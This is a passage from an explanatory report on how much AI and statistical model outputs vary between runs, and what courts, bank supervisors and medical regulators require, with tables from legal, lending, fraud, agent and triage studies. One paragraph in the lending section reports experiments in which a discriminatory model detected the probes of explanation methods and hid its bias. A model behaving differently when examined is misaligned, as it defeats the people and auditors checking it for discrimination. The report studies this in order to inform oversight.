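Another judge, Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta, saw some value in variation. United States v. Deleon (2024) concerned a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. To find out what people ordinarily mean by that phrase, Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each. The answers varied in wording, length and detail but shared the core idea of restraint by physical force, physical means or a barrier. In a separate opinion, Newsom argued that one would expect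 modest variation when asking a number of ordinary people.

His argument depends on the kind of question he asked. People use a phrase in slightly different ways, so a spread of answers about its meaning can be informative, although repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for a survey of different people. A bank balance has one correct value, so a spread of answers about it reflects only the model's variation. If the office's model finds undeclared wages in six runs out of ten, that doesn't mean the applicant earned 60 percent of them. Ten runs are also a small sample. Even if a model gives the same answer all ten times, the 95 percent upper bound on how often it would give a different answer is 26 percent.

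Newsom used chatbots to help interpret a legal text. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) instead asked models which party should win a case. They turned real cases into 500 questions, each with the facts and both parties' arguments, and put each question repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at temperature zero. All three models sometimes changed the winner, Claude 3.5 on about one question in ten and Gemini 1.5 on about half.

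Those models are now obsolete, so the figures are useful mainly as history. Newer models still changed their judgments in the Auckland study of AI peer review, but that doesn't show how often they do so on legal questions. To find out how stable a particular answer is, a lawyer has to repeat the question to the model that produced it.

### The reliability test for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that can help judges assess a method, including whether anyone has tested it, what its error rate is, whether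 standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

Nothing in that list requires two runs to match. Variation between runs can still count against a method, because it adds to the error rate and because an expert needs some standard for how many runs to do and which result to report. A DNA laboratory can address both points with validation studies and a written procedure, but an expert who typed one question into a chatbot usually can't.

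Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but difficulty arises when someone else presents the output. In the abstract of an article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The caseworker in the benefit case could exploit the same gap.

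The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The first draft would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) says that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

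The committee's revised draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side.

Repeatability comes up twice in the explanatory note to the revised draft. When deciding whether to admit an output, a court would normally consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". The "or" matters because an examiner might be able to audit a sampled answer from complete records even if no second run would reproduce it. If the court admits the output, the opponent might still attack it at trial by showing "prior inconsistencies", much as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier statement. Runs that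 gave other answers would be obvious examples.

None of this is law. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the revised draft for comment, and the committee above it also declined to act in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

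Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, though there are many exceptions, and Bellin would extend that rule to AI output. According to Furman's report, the present hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's change would exclude the caseworker's testimony unless an exception applied. If one did, the applicant could probably show the jury the model's answers from other runs, because existing rules let a lawyer attack an absent speaker's credibility with the speaker's inconsistent statements.

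### Questions for the opposing lawyer

Until a rule settles the matter, a lawyer facing this kind of evidence has to expose its weaknesses case by case. The precision studies, the Weber ruling and the draft note to Rule 707 suggest these questions:

1. What exactly went into the system? The answer should include the full prompt, the documents, the model version, the settings and any search results. The expert in Weber couldn't supply even the prompt.
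2. How many runs were there, and what did the others show? A party that ran the model ten times may have brought only the most helpful answer.
3. Does the variation cross a line that matters? A range of 0.3 percent may be harmless in a rough estimate of damages but decisive if a legal limit falls inside it.
4. Why wasn't the variation smaller? A DNA laboratory can run its simulation for longer, and an analyst can replace a chatbot's arithmetic with a spreadsheet.
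5. What happens under another reasonable assumption, or with another program? In the DNA studies, this mattered far more than a change of seed.
6. How often is the system right on cases with known answers that resemble this one? Accuracy on clear bank statements says little about blurred scans with missing pages.
7. Can the opposing side's own expert test the same version? If the provider has withdrawn it, new runs on its successor can't show how it would have behaved.
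8. Who can explain the result under cross-examination? If the only witness is the person who pressed the button, the lawyer should ask the judge to require an expert.

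## Meet the requirements of lending and banking

A court usually examines a model's output after a dispute has begun, but bank supervisors can ask about a model at any time. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan in the United States, supervisors may ask how the bank tests the model, and the applicant is entitled to know why the bank refused her. Supervisors' guidance on models is mostly advisory, but the law requires the bank to give its reasons. A bank that fails to do so can break the law even if its model refuses her on every run.

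### What US supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had guided US banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

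SR 26-2 describes three parts of checking a model, none of which requires two runs to produce the same output. The bank examines the model's design and assumptions, compares its outputs with what later happened, and keeps monitoring it in use.

The guidance isn't enforceable in itself. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they say in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model management. Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads the same application.

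SR 26-2 also leaves out fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from her payslips, and a fixed rule refuses anyone who earns less than a set amount. On a plain reading, SR 26-2 covers neither part, even though a misread payslip could get her refused.

Banks still have to manage such systems. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test their generative AI. By June, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, now have a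 shared list of questions, documents and risk tiers.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would "in the near future" request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 13 November, though the agencies could have published one elsewhere.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, is a framework for the agency's own examiners. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. It creates no enforceable standards, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it suggests that a bank may adapt its checks to a system's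 non-determinism and set monitoring thresholds to suit the system's expected variability. An examiner could reasonably ask how much variation the bank expects, and the bank would need to have run the same case more than once to answer.

Research papers can be out of date on these rules. Zhou and colleagues still named SR 11-7 among banks' strict mandates in a version dated 27 May 2026, nearly six weeks after SR 26-2 replaced it. Papers published before the replacement were right to cite SR 11-7, but a bank should no longer rely on them for what US supervisors expect.

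British supervisors take a broader approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Under the principles, which don't exclude AI, banks should consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. They should also document their models well enough for an independent expert to replicate the results. A bank that samples its model's answers would struggle to do this unless it recorded the seeds. In the European Union, credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the logging duties described earlier will apply to it.

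### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give a refused applicant in the United States firmer rights. A lender normally has 30 days to notify her of its decision. It must state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't simply tell her she failed to reach the qualifying score.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders choose how to pick the main reasons from a credit score. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant.

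The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest item on its sample form isn't enough if that item isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of either circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular doesn't remove it.

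A lender can pass a test of decision-level reproducibility and still have trouble with this duty. Many lenders calculate the score with one program and work out the reasons with another. If the first program is deterministic and the second uses random sampling, a refused applicant gets the same decision on every run but may get different reasons.

### How the reasons can change

The second program often calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the factors that produced it. Suppose a model predicts the risk that an applicant won't repay a loan, using only her income and missed payments. Given neither, it predicts the average risk, 30 percent. It predicts 40 percent given only her income, 50 percent given only her missed payments, and 70 percent given both.

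Income's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after missed payments. It adds 10 points if it comes first (30 to 40) and 20 if it comes second (50 to 70), so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Missed payments add 20 or 30 points, for an average of 25. The two values add up to 40, which is how far her risk is above average. Missed payments would be the first reason on her letter because they contribute more.

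With 20 factors, an exact calculation of this kind has to consider 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. A program called KernelSHAP tries only a random selection of them. For each one, it replaces some of the applicant's details with values from other people and checks how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results to estimate each factor's contribution. A different seed selects different combinations, so two factors with similar contributions can swap ranks. If they are ranked third and fourth, one of the applicant's three stated reasons changes.

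TreeSHAP avoids the random selection by calculating the contributions exactly. It works only on models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree has a limited number of branches, so the program can work through all of them.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on public lending data from Germany and Taiwan. They trained three tree-based models on each dataset and chose 50 people at random. For each person, they kept the model fixed and ran each explanation method 30 times with different seeds. The table shows the average overlap between the top three reasons from different runs, where 1 means the lists were always the same.

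| Method | Combinations sampled | German data, 20 factors | Taiwanese data, 23 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TreeSHAP | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They interpret 0.76 as meaning that roughly one run in four gives the applicant a different set of reasons. This is too low. Their measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of reasons that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. If two lists share two of their three reasons, they contain four different reasons between them, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose all the lists that differ do so by one reason, and let d be the share of pairs that differ. Then

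average overlap = (1 − d) × 1 + d × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5d

An average of 0.76 means that d is 0.48, so nearly half of all pairs differ. On the Taiwanese data, the share is 58 percent. One in four would be the right figure for pairs only if differing lists had no reasons in common, which is unlikely when the same model is scoring the same person. It is also too low for the share of runs that depart from a person's most common list, which must be at least 28 percent on the German data if the lists differ by one reason.

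They also report that some factors moved by up to 25 places in the Taiwanese data, which can't be right either, because a list of 23 factors allows a move of 22 at most. This error doesn't affect the overlap results, which show a clear improvement with more samples.

Regulation B does not require an overlap of exactly 1, although Zhou and colleagues state that legal compliance does. However, a lender must give its principal reasons, and it would struggle to defend two different lists from the same method, model and application. Increasing the samples from 100 to 5,000 makes the problem much smaller, but on the Taiwanese data up to 14 percent of pairs would still differ. A lender with a tree-based model has little reason to accept this, because TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time. Saving and reusing the seed would make the list repeatable but no closer to the exact one.

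A lender can also use an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor. The lender can then read the reasons for a decision from the model's tables, without needing a second program to estimate them.

Stable reasons aren't necessarily the true ones. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built a discriminatory model to fool explanation methods that work by altering a person's details. The model stopped discriminating whenever it received the artificial combinations of details these methods create, and the sensitive factor disappeared from the top of the list of reasons in 85 to 100 percent of cases. More samples wouldn't have exposed the discrimination. TreeSHAP's explanation is exact only for the particular model it is applied to, so retraining that model can also change the reasons.

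### Reports of suspicious activity

Banks must also report suspected money laundering to the US Treasury in suspicious activity reports. In the test on 100 synthetic reports described earlier, Zhou and colleagues ran each model ten times on one, two and four processors. All ten runs gave identical text when the number of processors was fixed, but only 82 to 85 percent of the outputs matched between one processor and four.

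A bank could therefore test its system thoroughly on one machine, find no variation, and get different text after moving it to a larger one. It should repeat the test before such a move. It should also test under a realistic load, because Zhou and colleagues changed only the number of processors.

If the 96 to 99 percent overlap in the extracted details is an average over all 100 reports, it is raised by the large majority whose text didn't change at all. Among the reports whose text did change, the overlap would then be about 93 percent for the steadiest model and 78 percent for the least steady. An investigator would notice a missing name or account number in one of those reports, however high the average. The models were small and the reports artificial, so a bank would need to measure the overlap on its own documents.

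Training can also change a model's decisions. Zhou and colleagues trained three types of fraud-detection model on about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions, using 50 seeds for each. Between 23 and 30 percent of the transactions changed label from seed to seed, depending on the type. The type with the most changes uses no random sampling when it runs, so running the same trained model twice would have given the same labels. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month needs to compare the old and new versions on the same cases, even if each version is repeatable.

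### Are smaller models more consistent?

Some researchers advise banks to choose small language models because they more reliably give the same output for the same input. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. Each model ran 16 times per condition. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

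| Model | Filings | Messages | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks, and they label the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance. However, a system that varies one time in six could produce sixteen identical outputs by chance.

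The experiment also can't show that size caused the difference. The five models came from different developers, and Qwen ran on a local machine while the others ran on IBM's cloud service. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning, and both features can amplify small differences in arithmetic. It uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than either small model uses. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, was as consistent as the small models on two of the three tasks.

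*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later paper by one of the same researchers, gives a more direct reason for doubt. It put the same 8-billion-parameter Granite model in the most consistent group when it ran locally and in a less consistent group when it ran on IBM's cloud. Since the model's size didn't change, something about the service probably made the difference. Granite had been perfectly consistent on that cloud service in the 2025 study, which suggests that a bank can't rely on an old test of a system it rents.

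The scores also measure wording, and two differently worded database queries can return the same figures. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 12.5 percent would be a serious problem for a bank that needed identical text, but it doesn't show how often a loan decision would change. The researchers chose the label "non-compliant" themselves, and neither SR 26-2 nor Regulation B requires identical text.

### Consistency and accuracy in financial agents

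Khatchadourian then measured decisions in more than 4,700 runs of agents at temperature zero. The agents used tools to look up information, then handled alerts about transactions, proposed trades, or errors in financial data. Each task had 50 cases with known answers. Khatchadourian counted a case as consistent only if every run gave the same decision, and scored accuracy by majority vote.

The agents had to escalate, dismiss or investigate each transaction alert. The correct answers were 15 escalations, 25 dismissals and 10 investigations. The last row of the table, which isn't from the study, shows how a program that dismissed every alert would have scored.

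| Model | Consistent cases | Accuracy | Cases with the same tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 35% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 33% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 69% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 40% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 52% | 66% |
| Always dismiss | 100% | 50% | not applicable |

Qwen's perfect consistency came largely from choosing "investigate" for 76 percent of the alerts. A program that dismissed every alert would have been just as consistent, and more accurate than four of the six models, but it would have missed every sanctioned customer. On the data errors, a program that always chose an automatic fix would have scored 60 percent, while the best model scored 43 percent. A bank should therefore compare a consistent model with a program that always gives the same answer before treating consistency as a sign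 of quality.

The models in the study are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what a current model would do. The distinction between decisions and tool calls is still useful. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same decision in every run on 72 percent of the alerts but used the same tools in the same way on only 44 percent. An examiner who wanted to retrace the investigation would find differences even where the decision matched.

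Across all the models and tasks, Khatchadourian found no detectable link between consistency and accuracy. The correlation was −0.11, with a 95 percent interval from −0.49 to 0.31, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate negative correlation or a weaker positive one. It had only 21 combinations of model and task, two of which covered just two cases each.

The number of runs per case also varied, at least on the alerts, from three to eight. Unanimity is harder to reach with more runs, so the test may have been stricter for some models than for others.

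An earlier abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents* reported a correlation of 0.45 between consistency and faithfulness, which is how well the evidence an agent retrieved supports its decision. Khatchadourian withdrew that finding in the March 2026 version, explaining that it came from reconstructed data. The new runs measured accuracy instead of faithfulness, so they don't show whether consistent agents use evidence better.

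Khatchadourian argues that banks need a strict standard because an examiner who replays several past decisions will expect all of them to match. If each decision independently has a 95 percent chance of matching, all 20 decisions in a set will match only 36 percent of the time. This is a good reason to keep a record that doesn't depend on running the model again.

The case for choosing a model for consistency first is weaker. Khatchadourian contends that accuracy figures aren't trustworthy until a model is highly deterministic, but a bank can estimate the average accuracy of a system whose outputs vary by testing enough cases. A bank that chose Qwen for its perfect consistency on the alerts would send about three-quarters of them to investigators, although only a fifth needed investigating.

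## Meet the requirements of medicine

Bank supervisors have only begun to ask how much variation a bank expects from its AI. Makers of medical instruments have had to answer the same question about their products for decades, because a blood test or scan rarely gives exactly the same reading twice.

### How medicine handles measurements that vary

Medicine distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines both in the words of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree under different conditions chosen in advance, such as another hospital, operator or machine. This meaning of reproducibility is narrower than the one used in computing.

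If a home blood-sugar meter's repeated readings of the same sample have a standard deviation of 4 mg/dL, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 mg/dL. Then 95 percent of pairs will differ by no more than 1.96 × 5.7, or about 11 mg/dL.

Whether 11 is good enough depends on what patients do with the reading. ISO 15197, the international standard for these meters, limits the size of errors and also uses a chart to sort them by their effect on treatment. At least 99 percent of readings must fall in the two zones where the error would have little or no effect. A reading that is 30 too high is unlikely to cause harm if the true value is 250, but if the true value is 55, the meter shows 85 and hides dangerously low blood sugar.

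Only part of this approach suits a model that gives advice. A nurse can average three blood-pressure readings, but no one can average "stay at home" and "go to the emergency department". A hospital that rents its model also doesn't control the server load, so it can't hold the conditions constant, and its repeatability test will include some variation that a laboratory would count under reproducibility.

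Someone also has to decide which conditions to vary. Shyr and colleagues varied the instructions. They tested three models, all now old, on 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, using five sets of instructions and running each combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

Their reproducibility score for meaning averages the 100 answers to each set of instructions before comparing the sets, so a model that split evenly between two diagnoses under every set could score as perfectly reproducible. A hospital would learn more by counting how often the model recommended each action. Sorting errors by consequence is easier to apply here, since it works for advice as well as for numbers.

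### What the FDA asks for

The FDA has published several documents that bear on repeated runs, and they differ in status.

| Document | Status | Relevance to repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI device software guidance, January 2025 | Draft | Evidence of repeatability |
| Guidance on planned changes, August 2025 | Final but not binding | Changes the FDA approves in advance |
| Generative AI discussion paper, August 2026 | Not guidance, even in draft | Possible tests with repeated runs and rewording |
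| Quality system rules | Binding | Control of design changes |

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks for evidence of accuracy, reliability and repeatability in both clinical and non-clinical settings, according to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is marked "Not for Implementation". In April 2026 the head of the agency's device centre still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has that version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publishing plan.

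The discussion paper covers language models in more detail. The news site Digital Health Insights quotes its warning that tests developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten elements the agency might test. One element covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input and long conversations. The tests would apply to the finished device as patients or doctors use it, so showing that the underlying model is stable would not be enough.

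The paper also proposes requiring more evidence for riskier devices, with risk judged by how strongly a device directs an action and how bad a wrong output could be. A device that advises people with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department ranks as high risk, even though it only gives information. Sending everyone there would also count as harm.

None of this specifies what a manufacturer must submit. FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the discussion paper doesn't communicate even proposed expectations. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the agency received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Another law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), says formal policy could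 be months or years away.

There is little precedent so far. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Both could be right, because a cleared product may not be on sale yet. According to Innolitics, the product uses a language model to converse with patients and a deterministic protocol to govern treatment, so the conversation can vary without changing the treatment rules.

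### Planned changes and unplanned ones

A manufacturer normally needs FDA review for a significant change to a device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US law then allows those changes without another submission if the device remains safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends what to include in a plan for AI.

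Version control has a firmer basis in regulation. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality system rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve design changes before making them. The agency's 2023 guidance on device software also recommends submitting a history of the tested versions, listing each version's date and changes.

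Such plans depend on the manufacturer deciding when its device changes. If it rents a model, the provider can replace that model overnight without following the plan. The discussion paper includes a question about how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates, and Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It also suggested to the FDA in 2024 that a manufacturer could rerun a standard test every night. Random variation makes such a test less sensitive, as with the benefit office's reference application, so one run a night could easily miss a change.

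### European devices and electronic records

European law is more direct about repeatability, as Annex I of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". This requirement is binding, whereas the AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness does not mention repeatability. The reference to intended use suggests that the duty depends on what the device is for. The maker of a triage tool could reasonably defend variation in the wording of its letters, but would struggle to defend a tool that recognises the same emergency only on some runs. The European Commission proposed revising the regulation in December 2025, so manufacturers should check the current text.

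In July 2025 the European Commission put out for consultation a stricter rule for medicine manufacturing, in a draft AI annex to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The draft ruled out critical uses of any model that might give different outputs for identical inputs, and it explicitly excluded language models from those uses. It doesn't cover triage tools or hospitals, but it shows that a regulator can demand identical outputs.

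Rules on electronic records only partly help with replay. The FDA's Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as those of a drug trial, and generally not to a hospital's own patient files. It requires time-stamped audit trails in which later entries don't hide earlier ones. Federal health privacy rules require US hospitals to have a way to record activity in systems that hold patient data. Both kinds of log can show who opened or changed a record, but they don't necessarily contain the prompt, the model version or the seed. A hospital could therefore comply and still be unable to replay the advice it gave.

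European manufacturers must keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years after they sell the last unit. The AI Act will require only six months of logs, so a description of the model may remain long after the logs of individual patients have been deleted.

### The same patient, three times

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) report the most useful recent test in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. They wrote 50 patient descriptions. Half the patients needed an emergency department immediately, and the rest needed a routine appointment or could watch their symptoms at home. On one day in August 2026, they submitted each description three times to six chatbots, in Chinese, through the ordinary websites with default settings. Two urologists classified the advice.

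| Chatbot | Accuracy | Same advice in all three runs | Emergencies missed at least once, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 94% | 92% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 94% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 91% | 90% | 0 |
| Ant Afu | 89% | 96% | 0 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 89% | 84% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 78% | 3 |

No two chatbots differed significantly in accuracy after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The most consistent chatbot, Ant Afu, was not among the three most accurate.

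Across the six chatbots, the advice changed in 33 of 300 combinations of chatbot and patient. The published error rates suggest that roughly 24 to 28 of these changes were between staying home and a routine appointment. Only three or four involved an emergency that the chatbot recognised in some runs and missed in others. An overall agreement rate would not distinguish between these kinds of change.

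Kimi missed one emergency, and in only one of three runs, so a test with a single run per patient would probably not have found the problem. A zero in the last column does not prove that a chatbot is safe either, because with 25 emergencies, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of emergencies it would miss at least once in three runs is 11 percent.

A hospital with direct access to a model could set the temperature to zero, but the advice might still change. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times at temperature zero on 43 video clips. The label changed between runs on 16 to 37 percent of the clips, depending on the system's setup. Even when a separate scorer gave the final verdict, the label changed on 19 percent of clips with the full system.

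### Different words or different treatment

Medical researchers have started to distinguish changes in wording from changes in advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, counts two answers as inconsistent only if the difference would change how they are interpreted or what the patient is likely to do.

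*Large language models for late-life depression* sorted 30 pairs of repeated answers from each of three chatbots in a similar way. For ChatGPT, 21 pairs were completely consistent, 6 were substantially consistent and 3 differed in a way that mattered clinically. For Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, the figures were 15, 7 and 6, and the answers in the other 2 pairs contradicted each other. The answers showed major differences in urgency in 1 pair from ChatGPT, 2 from Gemini and 4 from Doubao. With only 30 pairs each, these counts are too small to rank the chatbots reliably.

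The distinction matters even more when a model can act. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could order tests, drugs and referrals in a simulated hospital record system. Two small models attempted 50 tasks five times each, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. The table gives numbers of tasks, except in the last row.

| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
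|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs ordered, others didn't | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Runs that passed | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

Clinical content means details such as the test code, the drug or the dose. Comparing text would have been an unreliable way to identify these differences. Some runs called a referral "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and others "Orthopedic surgery referral", but both used the same code for the same procedure. Other runs sent an order to a slightly shorter web address. When the researchers sent the same order to both addresses on a real copy of the record server, the server accepted it at one address and rejected it at the other, although the benchmark had returned a success message to the agents for both.

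The benchmark's score didn't reflect much of the variation. For 22 of the 43 tasks in the last column, all five runs got the same verdict even though the orders differed. That verdict was almost always a failure, so the agents were failing in different ways. No task passed all five runs when the treatment ordered differed between them. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a stronger model might show none of these problems, and that the rates they report don't generalise.

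The researchers avoided temperature zero because their machine, which handled one request at a time, gave identical text every time at that setting. When they added other traffic, 4 of 12 tests at temperature zero produced more than one text. The tests used short medical questions rather than orders, but a hospital's shared server would be closer to the machine with added traffic.

### When someone describes the patient differently

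All these tests repeated an identical input, but patients describe the same illness in different ways, and relatives may play it down. In a test cited by Cai and colleagues, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) sent 960 requests to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, the advice for borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. The service also underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of true emergencies.

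A relative's reassurance adds an opinion that a doctor might also consider, so it changes more than the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a hospital should write several versions of a case with the same facts and run each one repeatedly. If the advice changes much more often between versions than between runs of one version, removing the randomness won't make the advice consistent.

### Are clinicians more consistent?

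Doctors' decisions vary too. The right comparison for a model's consistency across repeated runs on the same case is one doctor's consistency when she judges the same case on another day, rather than the agreement between different doctors.

*Accuracy and reproducibility of large language model measurements of liver metastases* reports a study in which two radiologists and three models estimated the size of tumours in 83 patients. One radiologist and all the models repeated the task at least a week later. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation comes from real differences between patients. It was 0.98 between the radiologist's two sets of measurements and 0.95 between the two radiologists. Between a model's own two sets, it was 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.25 for OpenAI's o3. Everyone measured the same preselected image for each patient,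 which probably made the radiologists more consistent than in ordinary work.

On judgments, however, a model's repeated answers can agree more closely than different doctors' answers do. *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma* measured agreement in ratings of reports on cancer scans. Agreement was 0.40 in one group of doctors and 0.67 in another, but 1.00 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Claude. Because this compares different people with repeated ratings by the same model, it doesn't show that any one doctor is less consistent than the models.

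*Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1 in BI-RADS Category 4* gave three older models each breast-imaging report three times. Each model's agreement with itself had a kappa between 0.73 and 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different raters, including radiologists, was only 0.09 to 0.40 on the detailed categories. A hospital that switched models might therefore see far more changes than one that reran the same model.

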